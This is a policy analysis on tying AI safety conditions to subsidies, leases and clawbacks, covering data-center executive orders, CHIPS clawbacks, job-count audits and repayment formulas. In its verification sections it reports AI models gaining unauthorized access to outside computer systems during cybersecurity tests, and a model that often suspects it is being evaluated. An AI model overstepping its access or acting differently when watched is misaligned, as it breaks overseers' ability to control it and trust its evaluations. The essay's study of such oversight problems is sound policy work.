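On January 14, 2025, President Biden signed an executive order that came close to exchanging a public benefit for AI safety commitments. The order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), in the Federal Register, told the Defense and Energy departments to find federal sites that they could lease to companies for data centers capable of training the most advanced models. It told them to include several terms in the leases. Companies would have to:

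- follow security standards that protected the facility and the model weights in it;
- sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to cooperate on evaluating models developed, run or stored at the site for national security and other significant risks;
- report who was financing the project, so that the government could assess risks to national security;
- take part in regular assessments of what the models meant for national security.

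These terms covered testing models and securing their weights, both of which developers had already pledged to do. A developer that ignored the terms would have been breaking a lease. The testing term was fairly weak, however, because it required developers to cooperate with evaluations but not to hold back a model that did badly. Companies also had to pay fair market value for the land, so the government was offering them a place to build but no discount.

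The Trump administration's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) revoked the order on July 23, 2025, six months after it was issued, ending its testing and security terms. In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the White House objected to the old order's "pages of DEI and climate requirements."

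The new order offers companies considerably more. It directs the Commerce Department to start a financial support program that could include loans, loan guarantees, grants and tax incentives. It also makes federal land available and speeds up environmental reviews. A project can qualify with $500 million in committed spending or more than 100 megawatts of new electricity demand. The order sets no conditions on how companies test their models or protect the weights.

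A signed lease might have kept its terms after the revocation, because it would have been a contract between the company and the government. An order to include those terms in future leases gave no such protection. If Congress had required the terms by law, the new president could not have removed them on his own.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, had recommended a different version of the exchange earlier in 2025. It proposed "Special Compute Zones" where companies could build AI clusters that use at least 5 gigawatts of power, as much as several large nuclear plants produce. The government would speed up permits and help finance power plants, and in return companies would have to protect their models against the most capable attackers, including Chinese state-backed hackers.

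IFP argues that competition gives developers a reason to spend too little on security, because a company that spends heavily may fall behind one that doesn't. Faster access to energy would compensate the company for the cost of security and allow it to keep up.

IFP's figures also show why speed could be worth more to a developer than cheap power. The data center hardware for one Nvidia H100, an AI chip common in 2024, cost about $45,000, or $11,250 a year over four years. Electricity for the chip cost about $550 a year. A company whose chips sit idle for a month waiting for a power connection therefore wastes about $940 per chip, enough to buy more than a year and a half of electricity. A government that can shorten the wait has something valuable to offer, even to a company with plenty of cash.

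The government can't take back the months it saved a company once it has issued the permit and the data center is running. It could threaten to shut the site down, but officials would be reluctant to close a multibillion-dollar facility over a missed security audit, and the company would know this. Loans would give them a less drastic option. IFP suggests, for other reasons, that the Energy Department release some loans in stages as projects reach set milestones. The department could make a security inspection one of the milestones and hold back the next payment if the company failed.

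IFP thought the security terms in Biden's order were too weak. For the most advanced sites, it recommended existing standards, including the strictest level of the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors. It said even these would not be enough without direct help from the intelligence agencies. IFP's conditions are mainly meant to prevent theft and sabotage, and would not commit a developer to hold back a dangerous model of its own.

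A government agency can stop buying from an AI company that breaks its promises, but its leverage depends on whether another supplier can replace the company's model. An agency that relies on the model would hurt itself by canceling the contract. The military may face this problem, since IFP expects many future military capabilities to come from models that private companies train.

### Clawbacks on federal support

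The AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* contains the most direct proposal for clawbacks on AI companies. AI Now, a research group critical of the industry, would rather end the subsidies, but where they continue, it wants Congress to attach clawbacks to all federal assistance, including tax breaks, loans and faster permits.

The clawbacks would be automatic and in proportion to the breach. Officials would have to check compliance against independent data, such as unemployment insurance records for claims about jobs, rather than take the company's word. A company that broke its terms repeatedly would lose its remaining support, repay what it had received with interest, and become ineligible for more. AI Now would also apply the rules to the parent company and all its subsidiaries together, so that a company couldn't avoid them by putting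 each data center under a different name.

AI Now's conditions concern energy, wages, stock buybacks, executive pay and disclosure, and none covers model testing. The enforcement design could carry over to safety terms, but "proportional" would be hard to apply. Officials can express a shortfall in jobs as a percentage, but they have no similar figure for a company that protects its model weights badly, or for one that received a faster permit instead of money.

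AI Now's precedent is the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes semiconductor factories in the United States. Its "technology clawback" applies to companies that take the money and then do certain joint research or technology licensing with a "foreign entity of concern," such as a company controlled by the Chinese government. Under the Commerce Department's rule, a violation "may result in recovery of up to the full amount" of the federal assistance.

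This is the nearest federal equivalent to a safety clawback. It is meant to protect national security, and the government can demand the money back even if the company has built the factory and hired everyone it promised to. The amount doesn't depend on proving how much damage the research did. Unlike in AI Now's proposal, the word "may" leaves enforcement to the department's discretion, and the repayment need not match the size of the breach. It is also easier to apply than a safety condition would be, because a licensing deal usually leaves a contract that investigators can find, whereas deciding whether a developer tested a model adequately requires technical judgment.

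AI Now reports that many other CHIPS conditions were not legally binding and that the government rolled them back as it carried out the law. Companies could not use CHIPS money to buy back their own shares, but they could use other money. BAE Systems won one of the first awards, worth $35 million, during a multibillion-dollar buyback program. A safety condition could have the same gap if it covered only models trained in a subsidized data center, because the developer could train its riskiest model somewhere else.

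The repayment terms turned out to be negotiable. Intel, which had won the largest CHIPS award, announced in August 2025 that the government would convert support it had promised but not yet paid into a stake of about 10 percent in the company. As part of the deal, the government gave up the clawback and profit-sharing terms on $2.2 billion it had already paid. As a shareholder, it also had less reason to demand money from Intel, because a large repayment would reduce the value of its own shares. Some people have suggested that governments should take stakes in AI developers too, which would create the same conflict.

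### Whether the benefits are large enough

The Texas exemption, one of the country's most expensive subsidy programs, is forecast to cost $1.6 billion a year for all the data centers in the program combined. That equals only about nine days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

State tax exemptions are more significant relative to construction costs. Losing them could raise the cost of a data center project by roughly 7 percent, according to Collins (2026) in *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions*. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments in its November filing, mostly for computing and infrastructure. If a tenth of that went to projects that stood to lose an exemption, a 7 percent increase would add more than $6 billion, which the company would certainly care about.

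Whether a company would change its behavior to keep the exemption depends on what the condition requires. Outside tests and better security would probably cost less than 7 percent of the cost of a large data center, so a company might accept them. Holding back a finished model for several months could cost billions in revenue and let competitors catch up, and few companies would do that for a tax break. How much a government would have to recover to deter a breach is a separate calculation. Even the easier conditions might have little effect, because, as Weber notes, researchers have long doubted that incentives worth a small percentage of a project's cost give governments much leverage.

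On this evidence, subsidies could plausibly pay for tests, security and disclosure. They are unlikely to persuade a leading developer to stop.

### Who receives the benefit

The company that gets the tax break may not be the one that trains the model. Google and Meta build data centers and develop models, so a state could hold either company to promises about both. Other developers rent much of their computing power. Anthropic, for example, blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. The Texas Comptroller's *Qualifying Data Centers Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the "qualifying owner" is the owner of the building, who may or may not operate the data center.

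Suppose a landlord receives a $50 million exemption on condition that every model trained in its building goes through outside testing. If its tenant, an AI developer, skips the tests, the state bills the landlord, who didn't train the model and may have no right to inspect it. To protect itself, the landlord could require tenants to follow the testing rules and reimburse it for any clawback. If they refused, it would probably charge more rent or give up the exemption. The state's condition could reach the developer, but only if the landlord passed it on.

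Biden's order dealt with part of this problem. It allowed one company to own a data center and another to operate it. Its testing term covered any model developed, run or stored at the site, so a developer couldn't avoid the term by renting. AI Now's rule about parent companies would not help here, because a landlord and its tenant are usually separate businesses.

A state could also make the developer sign the incentive agreement alongside the owner and share the liability. This would work best for a large data center with one long-term tenant. A cloud company that serves thousands of customers from the same building would find it much harder to arrange.

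### Companies that can decline

Any company can avoid the conditions on a subsidy by refusing the subsidy. The companies least interested in safety would be the most likely to refuse, because they would have to change the most to comply. A subsidy might therefore attract mainly companies that already test and secure their models carefully. It could still be useful if it stopped them from dropping those practices later, but it would not reach the companies that worry governments most.

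Developers can also look for a better offer. If Texas adds a safety condition and Ohio does not, a company can build in Ohio. Weber argues that no government would be at a disadvantage if all of them adopted accountability terms together, which is an argument for federal rules. Even then, companies could go abroad. IFP reported that Gulf countries were offering cheap energy and investment from their sovereign wealth funds. But building abroad has drawbacks, including limits on the American chips that companies can take with them.

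Foreign developers may never need an American benefit. Zhipu, one of the Seoul signatories that missed the deadline for a safety framework, is based in China, where state institutions offer their own support. IFP cites a $140 billion commitment by the state-owned Bank of China to build AI data centers for Chinese companies. The United States can try to restrict these developers in other ways, such as export controls on chips, but it has no subsidy to take back from them.

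Clawbacks also cannot undo the release of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. If a subsidized developer broke its agreement by publishing a dangerous model, the government could recover the subsidy, but the people who had downloaded the weights would still have them. Those people would have signed no agreement, and most would have received nothing that a government could withhold. Open-weight models are downloaded widely. In its early 2025 recommendations for the government's AI Action Plan, IFP counted about 30 million downloads of Meta's open models and 15 million of DeepSeek's in a single month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Chinese companies have since taken the lead in open-weight models.

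## How to tell whether a safety condition was met

The state can bill its manufacturer for $2 million only if it can show that the plant employs 300 people rather than 500. Job numbers are about the easiest thing for a company to prove, and the two sides still argue about how to count them. Some AI safety conditions would be nearly as easy to check, but others depend on questions that even well-informed outside reviewers can't yet answer with confidence.

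### Counting jobs

Every quarter, an American employer sends its state's unemployment insurance office a list of its workers and what it paid each of them. A subsidy official can compare this list with the headcount the employer submitted to claim its subsidy. The employer writes the list itself but can't easily falsify it to suit a subsidy agreement. It owes tax on at least part of the wages, so inventing workers would cost it money. If it left real workers out, the office could find out when they lost their jobs and claimed unemployment benefits.

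Most states record wages but not hours, so the official can't tell a part-time worker from a badly paid full-time one. Temporary workers are listed under the agency that supplies them, and a company with several sites may combine them in one report. To resolve these problems, the official needs the plant's own payroll, which the company controls.

Suppose the payroll at the end of the third year lists 620 people, 380 working full-time and 240 working half the week. The plant then has 500 full-time equivalents, a measure that combines part-time hours into full-time jobs, so the company will say it has kept its promise. But if the contract required 500 full-time jobs, the plant has only 380, a shortfall of 24 percent, and a prorated clawback on the first $5 million comes to $1.2 million.

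Affiliated companies cause another kind of dispute. If 100 of the workers came from a warehouse that the manufacturer's sister company closed in the next county, their jobs are new to the plant but not to the state. When a company expands an existing site, the two sides also need to agree on a baseline, the number above which jobs count as new. A company that lays off 50 people the month before signing can rehire them afterward and report 50 new jobs, unless the contract sets the baseline at an earlier date.

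A careful drafter can settle these questions in advance, as Indianapolis did by setting separate targets and wages for new and retained jobs. Good Jobs First wants companies to report full-time and part-time positions separately, and a central office to publish the reports at least once a year. Counting the jobs is then mostly arithmetic, but some programs never check what companies report, and some agencies later agree to a looser definition of a job. Texas does check company reports, but has audited only a small share of its data centers.

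### Reports to legislators and reports to the public

*Tax Subsidy Disclosure and Local Economic Effects* (De Simone, Lester and Raghunandan, 2025) tests whether it matters who sees an agency's subsidy records. It compares state laws that require the agency granting subsidies to report on them to other parts of the state government, usually the legislature (internal disclosure), with state laws that require it to report to the public (external disclosure).

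The three accounting researchers studied 48,243 subsidies that 27 states granted between 2008 and 2015. The average subsidy was worth $330,000, according to *Tax Giveaways Create More Jobs When Someone's Watching*, a summary from De Simone's business school, Texas McCombs. The researchers left out the very large deals, which reporters watch anyway, and matched the rest with federal data on employment in each county.

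Counties that get subsidies probably differ in many ways from counties that never do, so comparing the two would be misleading. An earlier draft, *Tax Subsidy Information and Local Economic Effects* (2022), instead compared counties that had already received a subsidy with counties that would receive their first one later. It also controlled for lasting differences between counties and for anything that affected a whole state in a particular year, such as a recession. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design.

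In the published study, subsidies raised local employment where internal disclosure laws applied. Governments that adopted such laws could do without 1.2 to 1.7 later subsidies per county, saving $419 million to $594 million in total. Laws requiring public disclosure had little effect. Agencies got around them by switching to incentives the laws didn't cover, or by posting information too old to be useful. De Simone made the same complaint in Bloomberg Tax's *Billion-Dollar State Tax Subsidies Call for Better Sunshine Laws* (2025), and called for laws that require both internal and public disclosure, with stricter enforcement.

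A simple model in the 2022 draft helps to explain why agencies would do this. A company that falls short of its jobs target pays a penalty for each missing job. The penalty rises with the government's monitoring effort, *m*, and with the probability, *p*, that the public finds out. Hiring one more worker brings in some revenue, costs a wage *w*, and reduces the penalty by *m* + *p*. If *α* stands for the strength of demand for the company's product, the most profitable number of workers is

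*J* = (*α* − *w* + *m* + *p*) / 2.

Monitoring and publicity therefore change the company's behavior in the same direction. But publicity, unlike monitoring, also exposes officials to political damage when a subsidy fails. If they expect enough damage, their best choice in the model is to disclose nothing.

The study is only indirect evidence about clawbacks because it measured employment across whole counties, not whether particular companies kept their promises. It also had few states to use for comparison, since 93 percent had an internal disclosure law at some point in the period, and states that pass such laws may also run their programs better in other ways. But the result on public disclosure suggests that Virginia, which keeps the recipients of its data center exemption secret, would not improve enforcement much just by publishing their names.

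Frontier developers' safety disclosures also go mainly to the public. If the subsidy result carries over, a government that attaches safety conditions to a benefit should also require the responsible agency to report to the legislature on whether each developer has met them. Legislators control the agency's budget and can make its officials explain why they ignored a breach.

### Acts, states and outcomes

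How hard a safety condition is to check depends mostly on what the developer has to prove. This may be an act done at a particular time, such as running a test or filing a report; a state that stays true, such as model weights being secured to a named standard; or an outcome, such as a low risk of catastrophe. The entries in the table are inferences from the pledges and from how subsidy agencies check jobs.

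| Condition | Example | Evidence needed | How a developer could meet it on paper only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Test each model three times during training and deliver the results within 14 days | Dated test logs, and full results sent directly by an outside tester | Run an easy version of the test, or file a report that omits the worst results |
| State | Keep model weights secured to a named standard for the whole agreement | System settings, access records, unannounced inspections and attempted break-ins | Tighten security for the annual audit and relax it afterward, or keep a copy of the weights on a system the auditor never sees |
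| Outcome | Keep the risk of catastrophic harm low | Test results, monitoring records and expert judgment about events that have not happened | Publish a persuasive argument that rests on weak evidence |

A plant also has to maintain its jobs total over time, but employing people produces tax records as a side effect. AI development produces fewer such records, and the most useful may be bills. If a developer rents computing power, the cloud company's invoices could confirm roughly when it trained a model and how much computing it used. A developer that owns its data centers would have only its own logs and its electricity bills.

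### Checking what companies did

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check from the outside whether companies had kept their pledges. They used the wording of the eight White House commitments to write 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models and whether it empowers its trust and safety teams. They then searched for evidence on all sixteen companies up to the end of 2024, which required 480 separate decisions.

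The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had the six highest scores.

The researchers counted only what each company had published about itself and excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis. This was fair in one sense, since every company could improve its score by publishing more. But only one of the eight promises required the companies to publish anything, so a zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and the company may still have kept its promise in private. A company could also have earned a point without keeping its promise, for example by publishing a convincing description of a program for catching disloyal employees and then neglecting the program.

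The study is a better guide to disclosure than to compliance, so an agency couldn't use its scores to calculate a repayment. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show completion, and suggest that companies report on each promise six months after making it. The invented testing clause follows the first recommendation by requiring the outside tester's full results. If the tester sent them directly to the agency, the agency would not have to rely on the developer's account.

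Even an honest report can be incomplete. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup connected them to the internet. Anthropic had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models did. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which the company discovered in August while gathering material to share with METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

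If a contract had required a report on all such incidents by July 30, an agency that checked only whether Anthropic had filed one would have recorded full compliance. Anthropic found the gap because it was preparing to hand its raw records to someone else. This is a good reason to give an agency or its auditor the right to inspect the transcripts behind a report, even if they have time to read only a sample.

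Companies also need to keep some information confidential, which gives them another way to file an incomplete report. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June. Khan thinks the requirement for public transparency reports is the part closest to ready, because companies and regulators already have templates. But each developer would write its own report and decide what to remove as a trade secret or a security risk. The annual audit wouldn't correct this, because the auditor would test whether the developer followed its own framework, not whether the published report was complete. Khan proposes listing the fields that every report must contain, giving a regulator the full version in confidence, and appointing someone to settle disputes over what the public may see.

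### Checking security

The companies did worst on the White House promise to protect model weights, averaging 17 percent. Wang and colleagues looked for cybersecurity practices for the weights, a program for detecting insider threats, and limits on which employees could access the weights. That made 48 possible points across the sixteen companies, and the average works out to eight of them. Eleven companies got none.

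Some of those companies mostly use other developers' models and have few weights of their own to guard. Others may have had good security but not disclosed it, since publishing the details would help a thief. The low average is therefore weak evidence of bad security, but it shows that the public can't check this promise from what companies disclose.

An inspector with access to the building could judge compliance much more reliably. The contract could name an existing security standard, such as the Pentagon's certification for contractors that IFP recommended. Inspectors could check who had permission to copy the weights, compare that list with the access records, and hire a team to try to steal a harmless file stored under the same protection. At least some visits should be unannounced, because a developer that knows the date can prepare.

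A certificate still wouldn't prove that the weights were safe. A foreign intelligence service with more time and money might steal them even if the hired team couldn't. The condition should therefore require the developer to meet the standard, which an inspector can judge, rather than promise that nobody will ever steal the weights. If someone stole them despite the developer's full compliance, the developer would owe nothing. A government might dislike that result, but it is roughly how a jobs contract works when it excuses missed targets under defined market conditions.

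### Whether the risk is low

Proving an outcome takes a lot of judgment, as Anthropic's attempt shows. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims in its case on misalignment, meaning models that act on aims their developer did not intend. One is that severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice is "very unlikely." Another is that if such misalignment did exist, something would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Claude, Anthropic's own model, also reviewed the argument, but a government could hardly accept that review as independent.

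Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view that October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk as of July had been low, as Anthropic claimed, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and were not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

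If Anthropic's tax exemption had depended on keeping this risk low, an official could have cited METR's best guess to keep the exemption, or METR's opinion of the evidence to cancel it. Both citations would be accurate, and a court would have trouble choosing between them. To avoid this, a contract would have to specify how confident the reviewer must be and on what evidence, but reviewers don't have an agreed way to measure either.

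Jurkovic and colleagues also had limited access. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part of the review, although it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

An earlier review found flaws in a developer's evidence even with limited access. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model, and METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected to the survey's small sample and wording. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, and it would probably have disagreed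 based on Anthropic's report alone.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. This arrangement is much closer to what an agency would need, although Anthropic still picks the evaluators.

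Three weeks later, METR published its first results under closer access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it had to leave out. A government agency could read the full version, but that would not remove all the doubt. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together.

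A threshold may be no easier to enforce than a general claim about risk. Anthropic's policy has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it "plausible" that Anthropic's July models had already crossed this threshold, while agreeing that the risk of catastrophe was low. A finding of "plausible" would not be enough for an agency to demand repayment. Anthropic had also revised the threshold since its previous risk report, so a contract would have to specify which version applied.

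### Tests that the models outgrow or recognize

Developers and regulators usually look for dangerous capabilities by giving a model difficult tasks. A model that succeeds has the ability, but one that fails might also have it if the tester chose the wrong tasks or gave it too little help. If a model succeeds at nearly every task, the tester can't tell where its abilities end.

METR ran into this last problem with Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on its capabilities. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, and METR could not set a limit from the tests. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely on other evidence, including some from Anthropic. Five months later,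 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

Behavioral tests have a different weakness, because a model may realize it is being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2, 2026). Anthropic's August report had already listed as a limitation that models may notice tests more often than the company believes.

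Given the 96 percent figure, the model may have behaved well because it suspected a test, or it may have behaved as it would have anyway. The score alone can't distinguish the two. Subsidy auditors don't have this problem, because a plant has the same number of workers whether or not they know about the audit. A contract that paid a developer for good behavior on a test would also give the developer a reason not to look too hard for evidence that the model was responding to the test.

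Records of ordinary use could help, since the model is less likely to treat ordinary use as a test, but they are an imperfect substitute. The institute warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, so inspectors may learn less from these records in the future.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested a much simpler measurement. They proposed that developers agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each one only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested measuring this by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

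Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester takes a passage the model has not seen and records the probability the model gives to each word that actually comes next. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is

(1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*).

If a model gives one correct word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is the square root of 16, or 4. This means its predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

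Prediction error is an attractive measure for an agency because the agency could keep a secret collection of new text, run each model on it, and get a number without asking anyone's opinion. Stronger models would keep lowering that number until they reached the limit of how predictable text is, whereas a test can run out of difficult questions.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem, but argued that perplexity doesn't capture much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limits on perplexity would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks.

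Kaplan's objections are hard to dismiss, even though Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has an interest in which limits the industry adopts. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it better at predicting the next word of a novel. A developer could also get around the limit on how well models predict text by submitting a version that predicts slightly worse than the one it uses. The agency would need to confirm that it was testing the model in use, which again requires access to the developer's systems.

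With a perfect measure of ability, an agency could tell when a developer had to have stronger safeguards, much as the amount of computing power determines which models the invented testing clause covers. The agency would still have to find out whether the safeguards worked. Perplexity could reasonably be one of several triggers for a duty, but it can't show that the developer has carried out the duty.

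### Conditions an agency could check now

An agency could already enforce several conditions with ordinary contract administration, provided that it had the right to see the evidence:

- the developer published a framework, or filed a report with every required field, by a set date;
- it gave notice of a large training run, with dates and computing power that the agency can compare with invoices;
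- it gave a named outside tester access to the model for the agreed number of weeks, as the tester confirms;
- it delivered the tester's full results to the agency, with nothing removed;
- it corrected a listed security fault within the time allowed.

Standards for continuous security exist, and an agency could send inspectors, but it would need people qualified to inspect a frontier developer. Khan points out that the country has no established body of certified assessors for these companies. She suggests that, with only about five frontier labs to cover, a government team might be quicker to set up and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. Until an agency has such a team, it could enforce individual security measures, such as limits on who may copy the weights, more reliably than a general duty to be secure.

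It is too early to tie repayment to conditions that a model must lack a dangerous ability or that the overall risk must stay low. Khan makes a similar point about loss of control and self-improving AI, which are both central to OpenAI's proposal but have no accepted measure.

Meeting the conditions that are easiest to check is the weakest evidence of safety. A developer could file every report, pay for every test and then release a dangerous model. Texas has a milder form of the same problem, since a data center can create the required 20 jobs and still be a poor use of public money. Still, measurable conditions produce evidence that others can use.

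A contract could also give the agency something it can check when the level of risk is disputed. If the outside reviewer didn't agree that the risk was low, the developer would have 30 days to provide the records the reviewer asked for and would have to send the reviewer's objections to the agency unedited. The developer would owe money for withholding the records even if the risk turned out to be low.

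## How much is repaid and whether it deters

Once a state has shown that a company broke its agreement, the repayment clause determines how much the company must repay. Two agreements with the same jobs target can require repayments that differ by more than a factor of ten.

Suppose the manufacturer received $5 million at signing and promised to employ 500 people for ten years. It keeps the promise for seven years, then permanently cuts its workforce. The table shows what it would owe under five rules if it cut the workforce to 300 or only to 410. In the formulas, *S* is the grant, *J* the number of jobs promised, *A* the number left after the cut, *T* the length of the promise in years, *t* the years of full compliance, and *r* an interest rate of 5 percent.

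| Rule | Formula | Bill at 300 jobs | Bill at 410 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full repayment with interest | *S* × (1 + *r*)^*t* | $7.04 million | $7.04 million |
| In proportion to the shortfall | *S* × (*J* − *A*) / *J* | $2 million | $900,000 |
| Reduced by years of compliance | *S* × (*T* − *t*) / *T* | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Both reductions together | *S* × (*J* − *A*) / *J* × (*T* − *t*) / *T* | $600,000 | $270,000 |
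| Proportional, but nothing for a shortfall of 20 percent or less | 0 if *A* is at least 0.8 × *J*; otherwise *S* × (*J* − *A*) / *J* | $2 million | $0 |

Under full repayment, the manufacturer owes the same amount at 410 jobs as at 300, so once it has missed the target it has no financial reason to keep its remaining workers. Under the proportional rule, it owes $10,000 less for every job it keeps.

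With a threshold, the state doesn't have to argue over every missing worker, but the threshold also creates a cliff. The manufacturer owes nothing with 400 workers but $1.01 million with 399. The state could avoid this by charging only for the part of the shortfall beyond 20 percent.

Applying both reductions is the same as counting job-years (one person employed for one year). The manufacturer promised 5,000 job-years. If it cuts to 300 workers, it delivers 4,400, so it returns 12 percent of the grant.

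Massachusetts used this method with Evergreen Solar, a solar panel maker. In a grant agreement, the Massachusetts Development Finance Agency (2007) promised the company up to $10 million toward a factory in Devens. The agreement required 2,300 new job-years over eight years, and Evergreen permanently earned $4,348 of the grant for each one. If it fell behind the yearly schedule, it had to return the difference, without interest, but could regain the money by catching up. In the agreement's worked example, a company forfeits about $1.4 million, regains $391,320, and finishes with 2,070 job-years and 90 percent of the grant.

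Winston-Salem, North Carolina, required the computer maker Dell to repay all of its subsidy if its plant closed within five years and half if it closed after that, according to a local newspaper reporter (Craver, 2009).

### Full repayment after years of compliance

In the late 1990s, the glassmaker Owens-Brockway was planning to close its outdated plant in Charlotte, Michigan. The city offered it a twelve-year tax abatement under the same 1974 law that Ypsilanti had used for GM, but this time the two sides signed a contract requiring the company to upgrade the plant, keep at least 130 jobs, and refund all the abated taxes if it closed early. The company complied for more than ten years and made over $57 million in net profit. In May 2010, with twenty months left, it stopped production. The city demanded $4,015,875, and the Michigan Court of Appeals upheld the full amount in *Owens-Brockway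 Glass Container Inc v. State Tax Commission* (2014).

Owens-Brockway denied that it had closed the plant, arguing that equipment accounting for 70 to 85 percent of the original $33 million cost was still there. But more than half of that $33 million was for a furnace that nobody could move without destroying it, which cost $17 million, and the company had told the court elsewhere that the remaining equipment was worth $250,000.

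The company also argued that the refund was a penalty, and that increasing it each year encouraged companies to leave early. The judges answered that a well-run company's profits also grew each year. They thought the city's losses were hard to calculate because the losses depended on where the workers lived and spent their money. They considered $4 million reasonable compared with the profit from a plant that the company had once planned to close.

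An Ohio court had reached a similar result that May on a vaguer contract. The city of Westlake had given VWS, later called VSM Sewing, a fifteen-year, 50 percent property tax exemption on a new building. The company met its payroll targets for ten years and then moved out of Ohio. The agreement set no minimum stay, but it let the city change or cancel the exemption if payroll tax fell below 80 percent of the projected amount. A separate clause let the city recover past taxes after a material failure.

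The trial judge decided that VWS lost only its future exemption by leaving. On appeal in *Westlake v. VWS, Inc*, Judge Gallagher (2014) ruled that the company owed $359,913. He wrote that missing the 80 percent mark despite an honest effort would not have triggered the clawback, but abandoning the site with five years to go did. Judge Rocco dissented, noting that no clause required VWS to stay for fifteen years. He thought a trial should settle what the two sides had intended.

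In *Owens-Brockway, VWS, and the Problem of 100% Clawbacks*, Matthew Boch, then a partner at the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, criticized both rulings. A town gains jobs and investment year by year, he argues, so Charlotte got about 85 percent of what it had bargained for and all of its money back. The repayment would have been largest on the day before the agreement ended, when the city had almost nothing left to lose. Boch suggests that companies argue substantial performance, a doctrine that treats a nearly complete job as done and deducts the damage caused by the missing part. The Ohio majority had refused to apply it to a company that missed five years out of fifteen.

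If the two contracts had reduced the refund by years of compliance, Owens-Brockway would have owed about $558,000 and VWS about $120,000.

Boch is right about the city's loss, and the Michigan judges' point about profits doesn't really answer him, because a company's profit is a poor measure of what a town loses when it leaves. But he leaves out a practical advantage of full repayment, which is that it gives a company that can finish its term a strong reason to stay. Owens-Brockway could have escaped a $4 million bill by staying another twenty months, whereas a rule that forgives part of the debt each year makes leaving cheaper as the end of the term approaches. A company that expects to fail anyway does have the incentive to leave early that Owens-Brockway described.

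The same dispute would arise over a safety agreement, and the fair answer probably depends on which condition was broken. If a developer completes nine of ten scheduled tests, the government has nine sets of results, and it makes sense to reduce the repayment for past compliance. If a developer protects its model weights for nine years and neglects them in the tenth, thieves can take its newest and most capable models, so the nine years of protection are worth much less.

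### What Dell, Evergreen Solar and 38 Studios repaid

Dell opened its Winston-Salem plant in October 2005 and announced four years later that the plant would close. State and local governments had offered roughly $280 million, but Dell had to earn most of it over time. The company had collected only about $30 million, as Rose (2009) reported in *State won't collect all of Dell incentive money*.

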